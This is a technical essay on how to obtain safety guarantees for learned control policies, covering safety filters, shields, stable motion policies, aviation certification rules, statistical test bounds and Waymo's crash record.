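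In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the model is right. Dickson adds that the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or mass manipulation, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model accurately enough, and that even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in great detail. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models soon enough to help.

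The first objection applies to every proof in control theory. Engineers can deal with it for a cart or an aircraft because they can write short equations and measure the error in those equations. The objection about complexity is stronger. Attempts to write down all the possible inputs already fail for a camera in a room, and modeling a society would be far harder.

The proposal led Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. Since then the verifier has become the easiest of the three parts to improve, partly because AI can now do much of the work of improving it. A small team at Stony Brook University built a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, using the AI coding agent Claude Code to write the program. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 problems in the main track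 with no incorrect results. The competition also adopted a richer specification language, which can describe several networks at once and nonlinear relations between their inputs and outputs.

Verification has had no comparable success with the world model, and work in this area sometimes simplifies the model to make the proof easier. One set of problems in the 2026 competition asks for a stability proof for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The set replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which removes the sines and cosines that slow the solvers down. A verifier can then prove that the controller stabilises the network, but extending the result to the drone would still require a bound on the difference between the network and the drone.

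## Can hand-designed parts give a learned policy a guarantee?

Surrounding a large network with parts simple enough to analyse lets a designer prove something about the machine it drives, even if nothing can be proved about the network itself. A safety filter, for example, corrects the network's commands before they reach the motors. Other designs restrict the motions the network can express, or have it output targets that a hand-designed controller steers towards. The proof covers only what the hand-designed part enforces, which often falls short of guaranteeing that the machine stays safe and reaches its goal.

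### A filter after the policy

A safety filter takes the state $x$ and the network's command $u_{\text{des}}$ and returns the command $u$ that the motors carry out. Suppose that $S$ is a safe set and that the filter returns only commands that keep the next state in $S$. Then

$$x_t \in S \ \Rightarrow\ x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) \in S \quad \text{for every } u_{\text{des}}.$$

A system that starts in $S$ therefore never leaves it. The network only supplies $u_{\text{des}}$, and the argument holds for every value of $u_{\text{des}}$, so it would hold even if the network produced random numbers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety proof doesn't get harder as the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network. The proof does need the dynamics $f$, the set $S$, and an assurance that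 a suitable command exists at every state in $S$.

Filters differ mainly in when they intervene. Suppose the cart is rolling towards the wall at 4 m/s, the motor can brake at 1 m/s², and the network keeps commanding zero acceleration.

| Filter | Distance from the wall at the first correction |
|---|---|
| Barrier function with $a = 0.5$ | 16 m |
| Barrier function with $a = 1$ | 12 m |
| Reachability | 8 m |
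| Predictive, with five-second plans that end at rest | 8 m |
| Predictive, with three-second plans that end at rest | No plan exists at 4 m/s |

The barrier filter is the quadratic program described earlier, and it starts braking gently. The reachability filter passes every command until the cart reaches the edge of the largest safe set, then brakes fully. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "last-resort" filter. It gives the policy the most freedom but intervenes abruptly, while a barrier function generally protects a smaller set. In a study of 83 people driving in a racing simulator, a smooth filter of the barrier type gave drivers more comfort and a greater sense of control than a last-resort filter, and was at least as robust. The smooth filter and its safety estimate were both learned in the simulator, so this is evidence from tests rather than a proof.

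A predictive filter solves a planning problem at every step:

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}}\ & \|u_{\text{des}} - u_0\|^2 \\ \text{subject to}\ & x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_N \in S_f, \end{aligned}$$

where $x_0$ is the present state, $X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and commands, and $S_f$ is a terminal set. These are the constraints of model predictive control, and the same argument shows that if a first plan exists, later ones do too. The objective is different, because it asks only that the first command be close to the network's. If some safe plan begins with the network's command, the filter passes it unchanged.

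The last row of the table shows how a short horizon limits speed. A cart at 4 m/s needs four seconds to stop, so a filter that plans three seconds ahead has to keep the cart below 3 m/s even a kilometre from the wall. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for a miniature race car driven by either a person or a network trained by imitation. Memory and processing power limited the horizon, so the researchers enlarged the terminal set instead. It contains states from which a simple controller can keep the car near the centre line at constant speed. The filter kept the car on the track during aggressive manoeuvres without slowing it to the speeds that the terminal set alone would allow.

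### Backups and shields

The *Simplex architecture* switches controllers instead of adjusting commands. An unverified controller runs the machine until a decision module finds that the machine is about to leave the region where a verified baseline controller can keep it safe. The baseline then takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the baseline then stays in control permanently, so the unverified controller is never used again after one bad command. In their version, the unverified controller is a neural network that is retrained while the baseline runs and regains control once it is safe. They tried it on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

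Proving the baseline safe can be hard too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. One of its case studies uses neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16s. The networks sometimes output unsafe commands, but the checks prevent collisions.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that checks each command before passing it on. The filter computes the state the command would lead to and samples many plans from there, each ending with the robot at rest. If one of them is safe, the filter stores it and passes the command. Otherwise, it rejects the command and carries out the next step of the plan already stored. The robot therefore always has a checked plan available. Nobody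 has to prove that the program proposing the plans is good, because a poor one only makes the filter intervene more often. The proof assumes that the filter accepts the first command, since otherwise it has no stored plan.

For a system with finitely many states, the equivalent of a filter is a *shield*. To build one, a computer starts with all the states that aren't forbidden and deletes any state where every action might lead out of the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

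A shield of this kind rules out all risk, which can be stricter than the designer asked for. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best policy within the limit takes a risky action half the time, but a classic shield blocks that action entirely. The paper's own shield keeps a running budget of expected cost and mixes in the safest action when the budget runs short. A budget is sensible if the cost represents scratched paint, but the designer probably wants the classic shield if it represents a collision with a person.

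### Two filters on the F-16

The filter with the best record in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which is used on aircraft flown by people. It predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

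Air Combat Command reports that tests ending in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, and that more than 600 F-16s carried the system by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. An unconscious pilot is about as unpredictable as an untested network, so this record supports the claim that a filter can work without knowing anything about the controller it overrides.

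The Air Force has also flown learned controllers with a safeguard. In late 2022, it and the research agency DARPA gave machine-learning agents control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

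In 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights without changing the safety trips, which is the benefit that Hobbs and colleagues describe. The safety pilots never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights, but that doesn't show how often the automatic trips did. The final backup was also a trained pilot, which most robots don't have.

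A safeguard also covers only the limits it monitors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI locked onto targets itself in later tests. Limits on how the aircraft flies can't stop the AI from choosing the wrong target.

### Adding arrival to a filter

A filter that only enforces safety will happily let a machine stand still forever. It can also stop a machine that was on its way, as with the robot that came to rest behind the disc. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, fix this by adding a constraint to the predictive filter. Each plan has a cost

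$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) + V_f(x_N),$$

where $\ell$ penalises distance from the goal and $V_f$ is a terminal cost. The filter accepts only plans whose cost is below a limit, and the limit falls at every step. If the plan chosen at step $k$ cost $J_k$, the next limit can be

$$J_k - \zeta\,\ell(x_k, u_k), \qquad 0 < \zeta \le 1.$$

Suppose a machine with $x^+ = x + u$ starts at $x = 1$ with its goal at zero, and a network always commands $u = 0$. An ordinary filter would pass that command forever. Suppose instead that the filter limits the cost of each plan, where a plan is one step long and has cost $x^2 + u^2 + 2(x+u)^2$, and that $\zeta = 0.5$. If the first limit is 3, the filter passes the first command, whose plan has a cost of 3. The next limit is 2.5, which another zero command would exceed, so the filter commands $-0.14$, the value closest to zero that meets the limit.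 After that, the distance to the goal shrinks by roughly a tenth per step, although the network still commands zero.

Milios and colleagues prove that the machine converges from every state where a first plan exists, whatever the network commands. The proof requires a terminal set and a terminal cost like those of model predictive control. A designer who has these already has a controller that could do the whole task alone, so the network is worth adding only if its commands are better than the optimiser's. The filter also has to override some safe commands, such as a command to wait.

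### Wrong models, needless braking and dependence

Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded braking, but the filter is designed for full braking. If the network coasts towards the wall at 4 m/s, the last-resort filter brakes too late, as in the earlier example of weakened brakes, and the cart hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. The barrier filter with $a = 1$ starts braking 4 metres earlier, but by my calculation the cart still hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. Designing the filter for the weaker brakes would restore the guarantee, but cautious tuning only reduces the damage here.

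In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that when engineers estimate the model from data, the model's errors compound with errors in the safety certificate. They train a function that evaluates each pair of state and command directly, so the filter doesn't have to predict the next state. The version trained by reinforcement learning has no formal guarantee, because nothing bounds its learning error. Their guarantee for learning from an expert requires a controller already known to be safe and a bound on the learning error. The proof therefore depends again on facts about a trained network, here the one inside the filter. Any filter also needs the state as input, and if a camera supplies it, a guarantee again requires defining every possible image, which is difficult.

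Allowing for larger errors makes a filter intervene earlier, which reduces speed. Park and colleagues bound one part of this slowdown. Their filter overrides a command only when safe plans are rare, meaning that a plan drawn from the filter's sampling distribution has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being safe. Sampling can support such a bound because, if more than 1% of plans were safe, the chance of drawing 459 independent samples that were all unsafe would be below 1%. But a rare safe plan may still exist when the filter intervenes. If a robot must steer precisely through a narrow gap, almost all sampled plans may hit the sides, so the filter stops the robot even though it could have passed.

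A policy trained without its filter may rely on the filter in use. For example, if the simulator contained no wall, the policy may keep pushing towards one, and the filter then has to control the machine, producing behaviour that training never scored. One remedy is to train with the filter in place, so that the reward depends on what the machine actually does. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) reviews methods that do this with barrier functions, which can also prevent crashes during training if the model is good enough. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply their shield throughout training without a model, but their bound on expected cost depends on how accurately a network has learned to predict that cost.

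A policy trained behind a filter can also come to depend on it. The policy may learn to brake late because the filter always brakes for it, and would then crash if someone removed the filter. The designer can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the filter corrects the policy. Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

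### Policies that can only converge

A filter leaves the network free and corrects its output. A designer can instead choose a form of policy in which every permitted setting of the parameters converges. The best-known example is SEDS, the *stable estimator of dynamical systems*, which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard published in 2011. It learns reaching motions from demonstrations. With $x$ for the hand's position relative to its target, the policy sets the velocity to

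$$\dot x = \sum_k h_k(x)\,A_k x, \qquad h_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k h_k(x) = 1.$$

Each matrix $A_k$ describes a simple motion, and the weights $h_k$ blend these motions differently in different places. Training fits both to the demonstrations, subject to

$$A_k + A_k^\top \prec 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

This constraint guarantees convergence because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|x\|^2 = \sum_k h_k(x)\,x^\top A_k x < 0 \quad \text{for } x \neq 0.$$

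The squared distance to the target is therefore a Lyapunov function. The policy converges to the target from every position, including those far from any demonstration, so it doesn't drift away as a cloned policy can.

The same constraint rules out any path that temporarily leads away from the target, as *Euclideanizing Flows* (2020) explains. Suppose a hand and its target are one metre apart on a table, with a thin partition 90 centimetres high halfway between them. Since the distance to the target must keep falling from one metre, the hand has to be lower than $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.87$ metres when it reaches the partition. No SEDS policy can lift the hand over, however many demonstrations it is given. *Incremental Skill Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes this as a contradiction between the demonstrations and the stability constraint, which prevents accurate learning.

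Later methods use more flexible Lyapunov functions. One method combines several asymmetric quadratic functions, but *From Obstacle Avoidance To Motion Learning Using Local Rotation of Dynamical Systems* (2022) notes that it still can't produce motion directly away from the target. *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (2024) lists methods based on contraction theory, which requires neighbouring paths to move closer together. *Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems through Imitation* (2023) describes methods that represent the motion with a neural network and train it jointly with a Lyapunov function to guarantee stability.

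Invertible maps give much more freedom without giving up global convergence. Let $\Psi$ be a smooth map of the whole space, with a smooth inverse, that sends the target to zero. In the new coordinates $y = \Psi(x)$, let the hand move straight to the target, $\dot y = -y$. In the original coordinates this becomes

$$\dot x = -\left(\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial x}\right)^{-1}\Psi(x), \qquad V(x) = \tfrac12\|\Psi(x)\|^2, \qquad \dot V = -2V.$$

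Training now only has to find a $\Psi$ that bends straight lines into the demonstrated paths. *Euclideanizing Flows* takes its approach from *normalizing flows*, networks built from invertible layers. In two dimensions, such a layer can be

$$(x_1, x_2) \ \mapsto\ \big(x_1,\ x_2\,e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)\big),$$

where $s$ and $t$ can be any smooth networks. The layer is invertible whatever their weights are, because $x_1$ passes through unchanged and so $s$ and $t$ can be computed again and undone. *ImitationFlow* (2020) uses normalizing flows to learn motions with a random component.

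With $s = 0$ and $t = -4x_1(1 - x_1)$, the hand from the partition example follows an arch that is one metre high at its middle and clears the partition. Its distance from the target falls to 0.97 metres, rises to 1.13, then falls to zero. But the proof covers only convergence. Under the same policy, a hand that starts on the table 60 centimetres from the target hits the partition, because it has risen only 20 centimetres by the time it gets there.

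A policy that sets velocity from position alone also can't follow a path that crosses itself, because it has only one velocity for each position. The proof assumes that the arm follows the commanded velocity exactly. *From Obstacle Avoidance To Motion Learning* adds that training isn't guaranteed to find a map that fits the demonstrations. *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (2024) adapts learned motions of this kind when the surroundings change, and illustrates the problem with eight demonstrations on a six-jointed arm. Since the motion is continuous and converges from everywhere, it can't also avoid an isolated obstacle from every start.

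### A learned planner above a designed controller

Robots often have a fast inner controller that tracks targets, and a network can choose those targets instead of motor commands. Vernade and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah. They first trained an ordinary policy that set the torques at the six joints, then halved the friction in the joints. The runner's performance dropped sharply, because the old torques had different effects on the looser joints. The joint angles needed for running had not changed, so Vernade and colleagues trained another policy to choose a desired angle $r$ for each joint and used an inner controller

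$$u = k_r\,r + k_\theta\,\theta + k_{\dot\theta}\,\dot\theta$$

to track it, where $\theta$ is the actual angle. With fixed gains this helped only slightly after the friction changed. When an adaptive controller adjusted the gain on $\dot\theta$, the joints again behaved much as they had in training, and the learned policy could control the runner.

For a linear joint that meets the theory's conditions, the proof for the adaptive controller shows that the angle converges to a chosen reference response. It doesn't show that the network's target angles will keep the robot upright. Even the tracking proof doesn't cover this experiment, because foot contacts made the usual error signal uninformative and Vernade and colleagues replaced it with the one-step prediction error. They say this change doesn't preserve the guarantees of the linear case.

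To prove that the whole robot is safe, a designer has to restrict the targets too. Suppose a network chooses the target $r$ where the cart should stop, and the inner controller is $u = -(p - r) - v$ with no motor limit. From rest, the cart overshoots its target by 16% of the distance travelled. If it starts 10 metres from the wall, any target at least 1.5 metres from the wall is therefore safe, and a simple rule can reject closer ones. If the network can change the target while the cart is moving, the rule must also account for the cart's speed.

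### Falling back on a policy that arrives

In many tasks a designer already has a simple base policy that reaches the goal slowly, and wants a network to find a better one. In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) let a network act only while it passes a test of progress. The test uses the network's *critic*, which estimates the cost still to come. After each step, the algorithm tries to update the critic so that its value is at least a fixed amount $\nu$ lower than at the last successful update, and within bounds that depend on the distance to the goal. If the update succeeds, the network chooses the next action; otherwise the base policy does.

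The critic's value can't fall below zero, so if it starts at $Q_0$, the update can succeed at most about $Q_0/\nu$ times. With $Q_0 = 100$ and $\nu = 0.1$, the network can act at most about 1,000 times in a run. After that, the base policy acts alone and reaches the goal. The proof doesn't require an accurate critic, because this limit holds even if the critic's errors make the network's actions useless. In experiments with a small wheeled robot, the method achieved a lower total cost than two other learning algorithms when training was limited to a few episodes.

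The theorem covers reaching the goal but not avoiding collisions on the way. It also assumes that the base policy has at least a certain chance of reaching the goal from every state, which rules out machines that can crash or get permanently stuck. During one of its turns near a wall, the network could put the cart in a state from which even the base policy can't stop in time.

A designer with a model can close this gap by combining the fallback with a filter. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the base policy alone reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state. The filter passes the network's command only if the network has turns left and the next state is certain to be in $R$. A machine that starts in $R$ then stays in $R$, because the base policy never leads out of it, and once the turns run out, the base policy takes the machine to its goal. This guarantee holds for any network,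 but the designer still has to compute $R$, or a smaller set with the same property, from a model of the machine.

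## Why are model-based controllers easier to certify, and what can testing show instead?

To approve a controller for a passenger aircraft, a certifier, usually a government aviation authority, needs more than a proof about equations. It also wants evidence that the engineers wrote down everything the controller must do, and that the program does all of it and nothing else. Hand-designed controllers suit this process because an engineer can explain every number in them. Nobody can do that for the weights of a large trained network, so the case for a learned policy depends much more on tests.

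### What a certifier asks for

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* describes the standard's content as objectives, activities that can meet them, and evidence that the developer has met them. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that the number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software with no effect on safety.

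The cart near the wall can show what the evidence looks like. Suppose it now carries loads, so its total mass $m$ can be anything from 100 to 300 kilograms. The first requirement is that the cart, released at rest up to 20 metres from its goal, never hits the wall one metre beyond the goal. The motor force is

$$F = -25\,e - K_d(m)\,v,$$

where $e$ is again the position relative to the goal. How far the cart overshoots depends on the damping ratio $\zeta = K_d/(10\sqrt m)$. If $\zeta$ is at least 0.7, the overshoot is at most 4.6% of the starting distance, or 92 centimetres from 20 metres away. The engineer therefore writes a second, more detailed requirement: $\zeta \ge 0.7$ for every mass from 100 to 300 kilograms.

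A *gain-scheduled* controller meets such a requirement by looking up its gains in a table as conditions change. Aircraft controllers commonly use speed and altitude for this, and the cart uses its mass. The table gives $K_d = 72$ at 100 kilograms, 102 at 200 and 125 at 300, and the program interpolates in between. From 100 to 200 kilograms this gives

$$\zeta = \frac{42 + 0.3\,m}{10\sqrt m},$$

which is lowest at 140 kilograms, where it is 0.71. The lowest value in the upper half of the table is 0.72. The engineer designed the controller at only three masses, but this calculation covers all of them.

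A certifier can now trace each gain in the program back to the damping requirement, and from there to the wall. The tests have to exercise both halves of the table. If tests based on the requirements never run a line of code, either a test is missing or the line does something no requirement calls for.

The calculation assumes that the mass stays constant during a run. But an aircraft's speed changes during flight, and a controller that is stable at every fixed speed can still become unstable when the speed changes quickly. Engineers need further analysis, simulation and flight tests to cover those changes. Model-based controllers are easier to certify mainly because people can read them. DO-178C doesn't require a Lyapunov function, and many certified controllers have no stability proof for the full nonlinear aircraft.

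### What a trained network lacks

If a network with thousands of weights replaces the table and the formula, the requirement about the wall stays the same, but a chain of reasoning no longer links it to the numbers in the program. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, describes these links as "broken" when a system learns its behaviour.

| Evidence | Gain-scheduled cart controller | Trained network |
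|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Avoid the wall; keep $\zeta \ge 0.7$ | Avoid the wall, with no detailed requirement behind each weight |
| Trace to the code | Every gain comes from the damping requirement | Nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves |
| Test coverage | Each half of the table needs its own test | One test can run all the code |
| Argument for all stated conditions | A short calculation covers every mass | A solver may manage it for a small network; otherwise there are only tests |

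Coverage is not a meaningful measure of how well a network has been tested, because the network's program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. The earlier policy with a dangerous spike between 0.501 and 0.509 would pass this check with one test at 0.2.

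Dmitriev and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the trained network as the detailed requirements from which programmers write the code. The code then traces to the network, although the network still doesn't trace to any higher-level requirements. This gap doesn't matter at level D because the objectives for detailed requirements don't apply, and the paper concludes that a network can meet every level D objective.

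The gap does matter at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) studied a network that recognises airport signs and examined 23 of the objectives that level C adds. The developers met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the final program, and justified the other five through the design of the surrounding system.

Deriving a controller from a model doesn't always make it easy to certify. An adaptive controller may fly with gains that engineers never tested. For model predictive control, engineers have to show that the optimiser always finishes in time. A neural network with frozen weights, by contrast, is at least a fixed program. The FAA separates such "learned" systems from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and gives learning systems lower priority because their safety is much harder to assure.

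### Rules for learned components in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules for AI first. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. The comment period closed in August.

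Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only if they are trained offline by supervised learning, and will accept none at levels A or B. A reinforcement-learning policy that flies an airliner fails both conditions.

The FAA is starting with individual projects. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. This is a level D function because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins documented the network's design, training data, conditions for use and test results, and the FAA approved a way of showing compliance for this function. In 2024, the FAA estimated that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June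 2026, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI.

The two agencies are also taking part in work on a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first issue is limited to supervised learning, with no learning during operation, up to level C, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It could therefore cover a behaviour-cloned policy but not one trained by reinforcement learning. The committee was aiming for June 2026. In early December the standard was still a draft, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2026. The same page lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need, due in June 2027.

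Agreement on the document may not settle what counts as evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to the finished network. The agency wants measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input does.

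Road vehicles have no equivalent of the limit at level C. Three documents matter most for learned driving systems:

- *ISO 21448* deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a camera system misreads an unusual scene. Engineers sort driving scenarios into known and unknown, and hazardous and harmless, and try to shrink both hazardous groups.
- *ISO/PAS 8800*, from 2024, applies this approach and the older rules about faults to AI components. It covers training data and monitoring after release.
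- *UL 4600*, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. It leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

None of them requires a proof that a learned policy is safe from every state. Developers can argue from other evidence, much of it statistical.

### Three divided by the number of trials

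Suppose a policy fails in each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, such a clean record is unlikely. The largest $p$ that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. The 95% confidence means that if the true probability were above the bound, there would be no failures in $n$ trials less than 5% of the time.

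For a machine that runs continuously, let $\lambda$ be the failure rate per hour. The chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the bound on $\lambda$ is $3/T$. The usual target for a catastrophic failure of an airliner system is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. To demonstrate it by testing alone would take

$$T = \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours without a failure},$$

or about 340 years for a fleet of a thousand aircraft that never land. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. After a software change that could affect the result, the count would strictly have to start again.

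Nobody has tested a conventional flight controller for that long either. Its certifier accepts far fewer hours because the requirements, the trace and the design calculations give other reasons to expect it to work. A learned policy lacks those reasons, so the case for it depends much more on tests. A simulator can easily supply billions of hours, but the resulting bound applies only to behavior in the simulator.

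### Scenario, conformal and PAC-Bayes bounds

The $3/n$ rule applies only if the designer finishes the policy before the trials begin. If the designer tunes the policy on the same trials, the lack of failures is partly a result of the tuning. Three families of bounds handle cases like this.

*Scenario bounds* apply when the designer picks the best design that works in all of $n$ recorded cases. For example, the designer could record the cart's stopping distance in 1,000 gusts and set the braking point at the largest value. Only one number was fitted, and the chance that a new gust needs more room is again at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For a convex design problem with $d$ fitted numbers, the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \beta$ if

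$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} \le \beta.$$

With ten fitted numbers and the same 1,000 cases, the bound rises to about 1.6%. A network has far more than ten weights, and training it isn't a convex problem, so this version of the bound is of little use for a whole policy.

*Conformal prediction* puts an error band around a trained network's predictions without examining its internals. Suppose we test the network that estimates the cart's position from camera images on 999 new images with known positions, and the 990th smallest error is 5 centimetres. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the errors, so the probability that it is within 5 centimetres is at least 99%.

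The earlier proof for the camera-guided cart required the error to stay within this limit for every image. At 30 images a second, exceeding the limit on 1% of images means exceeding it about 18 times a minute. Successive images resemble each other, so they are not independent trials. A designer can instead score each complete run by its largest error. The result then applies to whole runs, but this requires many more recordings.

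*PAC-Bayes bounds*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", are about learned policies themselves. Before training, the designer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies. Training in $n$ environments changes it to another distribution $Q$, and the robot draws its policy from $Q$. If each run has a cost between zero and one, a common version states that, with confidence $1-\delta$,

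$$\text{expected cost} \ \le\ \text{training cost} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training moved the distribution. If it is 10 and the robot failed in 5% of runs in 1,000 training environments, then with 95% confidence the robot will fail in at most about 14% of runs in new environments. If the term were 1,000, the bound would be 76%. This is a guarantee for a learned policy, but even the 14% bound is far above $10^{-9}$.

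Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance includes an objective for such "quantifiable generalization bounds". All these methods assume that the situations in use come from the same distribution as those in the tests, or are at least interchangeable with them. For example, the weakly damped cart's thousand clean runs bound its failure rate at 0.3% for starts like those in the tests, but give no bound for a start from three metres. Similarly, the walking robot's clean record under random pushes does not bound its failure rate under pushes chosen by an adversary.

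A designer can allow for some difference between testing and use. If a fraction $\tau$ of use consists of situations that the tests didn't include, and the rest matches the tests, then

$$\text{failure probability in use} \ \le\ (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the bound from the tests. With $\varepsilon = 0.3\%$ and $\tau = 2\%$, this gives about 2.3%, almost all of it from the untested situations. To reach $10^{-9}$ per hour in this way, untested situations would have to arise less than once in a billion hours, unless there were some separate reason to expect the machine to handle them safely.

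### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo has one of the largest test records of any learned system that moves among people. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

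TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by the robotaxis. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is roughly 64 crashes over the whole distance, where human drivers would have had about 200. Chance could plausibly move the 64 up or down by a quarter, which is far too little to explain the difference.

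These numbers are good evidence that the cars caused less harm on average on the roads where they drove. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three if humans had driven Waymo's whole distance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to earlier versions. Remote staff also help when cars run into problems, so the record reflects the whole operation and not only the policy.

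On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones after service resumed. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

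The incidents show that Waymo's cars still handled a known kind of situation badly after an attempt to fix it. They don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, or that the 82% is wrong. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so mistakes by three cars in one closure are closer to one failure than to three independent ones.

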